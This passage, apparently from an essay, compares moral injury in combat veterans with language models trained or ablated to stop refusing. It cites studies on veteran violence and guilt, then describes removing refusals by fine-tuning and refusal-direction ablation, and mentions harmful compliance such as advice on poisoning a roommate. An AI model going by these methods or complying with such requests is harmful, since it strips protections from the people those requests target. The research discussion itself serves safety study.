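| Two or more traumatic events on deployment | 4.1% (two to four events), 5.1% (five or more) | 1.6% | 1.77, 1.65 | 33% |
| Alcohol misuse after deployment | 9.0% | 2.3% | 2.16 | 23% |
| PTSD | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.20 | 6% |

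The shares overlap, so they can't be added together. A man who saw friends die in a combat role, developed PTSD and started drinking heavily would count in every row. The table also doesn't prove that any of these factors caused the violence. Some men who drank heavily after a tour were presumably heavy drinkers before it.

PTSD can explain only a small part of the violence, although it gets much of the public attention. It roughly doubled the risk, but few men had it. Alcohol misuse also doubled the risk and was about four times as common. Exposure to traumatic events might account for more offenders than either, although the risk barely differed between men who had experienced a few such events and those who had experienced many.

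Hyperarousal was the group of PTSD symptoms most strongly associated with violence. People with it are constantly on edge and react strongly to possible threats, which is useful on patrol but dangerous in a pub. This leaves some room for a theory like Grossman's, because if battlefield reactions do spread into civilian life, hyperarousal is a plausible way for it to happen. But hyperarousal can also follow a car crash or an assault, so people can develop it without ever having trained on pop-up targets.

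Selection probably explains more of the difference in violence between veterans and civilians than trauma, alcohol or conditioning does. In the British data, violence before enlistment was among the strongest predictors of later violence, and measured differences between the men accounted for about two thirds of the gap between combat and other roles. The remaining difference is more consistent with the effects of trauma and alcohol than with those of conditioning.

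Leaving the military also seems to matter. *Risk and protective factors for offending among UK Armed Forces personnel*, which used the same group of 13,856 people, found that every type of offending increased after they left. Their training in violence had not changed, but they had lost a job, a routine and superiors who watched them, and some had left with mental health problems, which also predicted offending. Grossman expects soldiers to carry their discipline home, but for some of these men, restraint appears to have depended more on the military than violence did.

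## Whether the original scruples survive

A veteran who never hurts anyone at home may have lost his scruples about killing and have no reason to kill, or he may have kept them and acted against them in battle. His police record would be the same either way. But if training only overrode his scruples, he should feel troubled when he thinks about what he did. A model that has stopped refusing raises the same problem, since it may no longer detect harmful requests, or it may detect them and answer anyway.

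### Guilt after authorised killing

Moral injury is lasting distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something one believes to be wrong. The usual clinical definition comes from *Moral injury and moral repair in war veterans* (Litz, Stein and colleagues, 2009), which distinguishes this distress from the fear at the centre of most theories of PTSD. A man who killed from a safe distance, for example, may be ashamed even though he never feared for his life.

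The concept of moral injury is still developing. According to *Mapping moral injury*, researchers originally confused the disturbing event with the injury that may follow it. Harvard's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025) reports that American psychiatrists added moral problems to their diagnostic manual only in September 2025, by widening an existing category for religious and spiritual problems.

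Litz and colleagues think that how a soldier explains the act to himself largely determines how it affects him. If he decides it revealed a permanent flaw in him, he feels shame and avoids people who might persuade him otherwise. If he puts it down to the extraordinary demands of war, he can keep his moral beliefs and live with what he did. They expect training, comrades and rules of engagement to protect most soldiers during a deployment, but trouble may start at home, among people who don't share the military's view of killing. We would expect this pattern if the military setting had overridden a scruple without removing it.

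Their treatment assumes that guilt and shame are signs of an "intact conscience". This almost follows from the definition, because nobody can be distressed at violating a belief he doesn't hold. But it is still an assumption, and a clinician has to work out whether a particular veteran is suffering from guilt or from grief, fear or the expectation that others will condemn him.

### What killing adds to combat

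If soldiers keep their scruples, those who have killed should be more distressed than those who saw as much combat but killed nobody. Studies of Vietnam veterans support this. In a study by MacNair, cited by Litz and colleagues, men who had killed in light combat had more PTSD symptoms than men who had been through heavy combat without killing. In another, led by the psychologist Shira Maguen, killing had a greater effect than simply being in combat, according to UCSF (2009).

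The evidence from Iraq is weaker. *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010) uses screening questionnaires from 2,797 American soldiers, 40% of whom said they had killed someone or had reason to believe their actions had led to a death. The researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and three kinds of combat exposure: being wounded, seeing dead bodies and seeing someone killed. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome rose with a one-standard-deviation rise in killing or combat exposure.

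| Outcome | Killing | Combat exposure |
|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Depression | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Alcohol abuse | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Soldiers who had killed also had 47% higher odds of relationship problems. Maguen and colleagues call killing a "potent ingredient" in mental health difficulties, but it was about a quarter as strongly associated with PTSD symptoms as combat exposure was. Even this estimate may be too high, since three yes-or-no questions can't capture everything that men who killed had been through. But the question about killing covered both men who shot someone at close range and men who only believed their actions had led to a death, which could hide a stronger effect in the first group.

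The questionnaire didn't measure guilt about combat, so the study can't show that conscience caused the distress. In another study, described by Litz and colleagues, guilt accounted for 30% of the variation in a combined measure of two groups of PTSD symptoms, reliving events and avoiding reminders of them. Once the researchers took guilt into account, combat exposure no longer predicted symptoms. Guilt had little connection with hyperarousal, the group of symptoms most closely associated with violence among British veterans. The veterans most troubled by what they did may therefore not be the most dangerous, although Maguen's Vietnam study did link killing to violent behaviour.

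If training narrows soldiers' scruples about killing, they should be more troubled after killing a civilian than after killing an enemy. *Association of Combat Experiences With Suicide Attempts Among Active-Duty US Service Members* offers some support for this. Service members who had been directly responsible for a noncombatant's death were more likely to attempt suicide, even after adjustment for mental disorders. The link between responsibility for an enemy's death and suicide attempts depended on whether the person had depression. But *The role of measurement in moral injury care* notes that soldiers may feel they have done wrong even when they kept to the rules of engagement.

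Many soldiers who kill don't develop PTSD. In the Iraq study, 22% of the whole sample screened positive at the lower of two thresholds. Even if every one of them had killed, they would make up only

22 / 40 = 55%

of those who had, so at least 45% of the soldiers who reported killing screened negative. Some of these may feel guilty without having PTSD, others may believe that the killing was right, and a few may have lost the scruple altogether. Screening for PTSD can't tell these men apart.

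Moral conflict doesn't usually become moral injury either. In *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, 504 people had faced a morally challenging situation on deployment, but eight had enough symptoms to reach the cutoff for moral injury. The veterans' examples were mostly of things they had seen or been unable to prevent, so the study provides little evidence about killing.

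A recent trial gives better evidence that moral judgement contributes to the distress. Angelo (2026) describes in *Treating Moral Injury* how Maguen's team offered 100 veterans ten sessions of one of two therapies. One dealt directly with killing and encouraged acceptance and self-forgiveness, and the other dealt with the veterans' current problems. The first reduced symptoms of PTSD and moral injury more, and the improvement in PTSD lasted at least six months. Encouraging self-forgiveness would be pointless if the veterans thought they had done nothing wrong, but this therapy also had them talk about events that many had never discussed with anyone, which may have helped for other reasons.

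### Reflex first, reflection later

In *Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers*, Kilner argues that army training with pop-up targets and fire commands bypasses a soldier's moral judgement, so that he kills without deciding to. He makes the judgement afterwards, perhaps years later, and if he can't justify the killing to himself, he is likely to suffer enormous guilt.

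One of Kilner's examples is a young soldier who fought in Somalia and had no moral qualms at the time about shooting as many people as he could. Years later he thought about the dead men's families, and he was most upset by how easy it had been to keep pulling the trigger. He also remarked that what won him medals in Somalia would have sent him to jail at home. He was still judging the killing long after he had left the setting in which he was willing to do it.

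Kilner would keep the drills but have officers add a moral justification, so that soldiers trained to kill by reflex would also choose to do so after reflection. His justification is self-defence, which requires that the attacker be morally responsible for the threat, that the threat be imminent and to life or liberty, and that there be no other way to avoid it. He argues that enemy soldiers in war meet these conditions. A soldier who accepted this would still have a scruple about killing, but a narrower one that did not condemn what he had done.

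Another of Kilner's cases shows why a general lesson might not be enough. During the Gulf War, a first sergeant heard movement in a bunker and shouted for the people inside to come out. When nobody did, he fired three pistol rounds into it and killed two Iraqis. He seemed untroubled at first, but later attempted suicide twice and was in a psychiatric ward. He hadn't seen the men before he fired, so he couldn't have known how much of a threat they were, and learning Kilner's conditions might have made him feel worse.

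The cases fit the idea of an override well, but Kilner chose them to illustrate his argument. He says modern training has increased psychological trauma but gives no rates from before and after the change, and he relies on Marshall's disputed figures to show that the training worked. He also doesn't compare soldiers who learned a justification with soldiers who didn't. One sergeant told Kilner he had come to terms with fighting in Mogadishu, but credited his priest, his faith and his family.

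### Models that disavow their answers

Some helpful-only models also condemn their harmful answers after giving them. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, which found varying degrees of misalignment in such models, questioned them about harmful answers they had just given. Jinx and the helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called their answers inappropriate. The Haiku and Qwen models that the researchers had trained not to refuse did so very often.

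One of the researchers argued that compliance was the superficial response in these models, because they went back to claiming to hold the ordinary assistant's values when pressed. Another possible reading is that refusal was superficial and the models' ethics lay deeper. On either reading, training had changed what the models did more than what they said about it, as with the soldier from Somalia.

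Models that were also trained to have a coherent character, using synthetic documents about a helpful-only assistant, very rarely expressed regret and instead denied having feelings or ethical qualms. Haiku had described refusing as part of its own values after plain anti-refusal training, but after the character training it described refusing as something it did on a developer's instructions. The new character was incomplete, because the model often still said that its training had made it harmless.

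Kilner hopes for a similar agreement between what soldiers do and what they think of it later. But he also wants soldiers to learn whom they may not kill, whereas under their constitution the models comply with harmful requests of every kind. A soldier who feels no guilt because he shot only lawful targets is very different from one who would feel no guilt whatever he did. An army might still prefer the character-trained model, which is better at refusing when told to, but the model's restraint would then depend on someone remembering to give the order.

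The model's regret is weak evidence that a scruple survives. Post-training teaches assistants how to respond when a user challenges them, and a question about a harmful answer is likely to prompt an apology. The model may be apologizing out of trained politeness, without feeling anything. The disappearance of regret is just as ambiguous, since character training may have changed only how the model talks about itself.

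### Looking for guilt in the activations

The researchers also looked for signs of emotion that didn't appear in the models' answers. They adapted a method from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had a Qwen model write short stories expressing various emotional states, and used its activations to find a direction for each state, called an emotion probe. They then measured how closely the activations of their altered Qwen models matched each probe during an answer.

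The questions came in pairs that differed only in whether the user revealed a harmful purpose. In one pair, both questions asked which common houseplants are toxic if eaten, but the second added that the user wanted to slip some into a roommate's food. During answers to the harmful versions, activations matched the probes for "guilty" and "desperate" more closely, and those for "happy" and "calm" less closely. But the activations still generally matched positive states such as calm better than negative ones.

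The researchers conclude that helpful-only training probably isn't hiding strong negative emotions behind calm answers. Character training lowered the readings for guilt and desperation and raised those for calm, but it didn't meaningfully narrow the gap in readings between harmless and harmful questions. The readings still differed between the two kinds of question even in the models that denied having qualms.

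The gap isn't evidence that the model feels guilt. Stories about plans to poison a roommate tend to include guilty people, and a network trained on many such stories may represent guilt whenever the subject comes up. The veterans' distress is easier to interpret because the evidence goes beyond what they say when asked. Some also drink heavily, withdraw from their families or attempt suicide.

### Recognising harm without acting on it

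Kabir and Tiganj tested more directly whether altered models still recognise harm. They gave the models harmful requests and told them to rate each one instead of answering it. The models rated how far the request violated safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer would be to contain usable harmful guidance.

The reward-trained models gave harm ratings close to those of the original models, although they readily complied with the same requests when asked directly. The imitation-trained models lost most of their ability to judge harm. Ablation, which erases the refusal direction, left Llama's ratings almost unchanged but lowered Qwen's noticeably, so its effect on recognition of harm can vary by model family.

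Knowing what a safe assistant should do isn't the same as having a scruple, just as a burglar can explain the law on burglary and still break it. Kabir and Tiganj also tested whether the models would act on their knowledge. Before each harmful request, they told the model to consider whether the request was unsafe and whether a safe assistant should refuse, and to decide on its answer accordingly. The table shows the average harmfulness of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column gives the fall in harmfulness as a share of the largest possible fall, which would bring the score down to 1.

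| Model and method | Asked directly | Told to reflect first | Share of possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reward | 4.99 | 1.53 | 87% |
| Llama, reward | 4.98 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Qwen, imitation | 4.54 | 4.29 | 7% |
| Llama, imitation | 4.83 | 4.78 | 1% |

The ablated models again differed, with a moderate fall in Qwen and a larger one in Llama.

The reward-trained models are the closest match to Kilner's soldier, because they returned to something like their old restraint when an instruction made them reflect. A developer can make a model reflect before every answer, whereas the soldier reflects too late to save anyone. This would be of limited use to an army, because the instruction might also make the model refuse legitimate military questions again, which the army had wanted to prevent. It also would not stop a user who could leave the instruction out.

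The instruction comes close to telling the model to refuse, so the test partly measures obedience. The imitation-trained models had lost much of their general ability to follow instructions, which may partly explain why they failed to reflect and to rate requests sensibly. They may have been too damaged to show a scruple even if they still had one. Reflection might also fail on other models, since most of the existing helpful-only models ignored even a direct instruction to refuse.

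### Putting the refusal back

Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the models by restoring the original strength of the refusal signal. If a is the amount of an activation that lies along the refusal direction r, the repair is

x_repaired = x_altered + λ(a_original − a_altered) r

where λ sets the strength of the repair. In the earlier two-dimensional example, ablation turned (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6) and reduced a from 2.0 to zero. With λ = 1, the repair gives (0.8, −0.6) + 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2, 1), the original activation.

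This worked well on the ablated models, even though ablation had almost completely erased their refusal signal. The repair had to take the missing value of a from the original model's response to the same request. It worked only partly on the reward-trained models and not at all on the imitation-trained ones. The reward-trained models had kept much more of the signal, but it no longer stopped them from complying, and strengthening it wasn't enough to change that.

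A developer can therefore reverse a change even when nothing of the scruple seems to remain, as long as the damage is confined to one place and someone has kept a copy of the original. An army has no copy of the recruit, so if training removed his scruple, the army would have to teach it to him again. If training only overrode the scruple, it might return once he had time to think. The comparison with soldiers is weakest for the imitation-trained models, which no longer reliably label harmful requests as harmful. The soldiers in Kilner's account, by contrast, are tormented because they know they have killed someone.

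Even a soldier with an intact conscience might not refuse the next time. Litz and colleagues note that guilt generally makes people less likely to break the law and more likely to make amends, but shame can make them angrier and less able to empathise. The studies of killing and distress followed veterans' symptoms, not their later decisions under fire. A man can regret a killing for the rest of his life and still shoot at the next target, particularly if his training was designed to make him shoot before he thinks. A researcher could easily check this in a model by waiting for it to express regret and then repeating the request.
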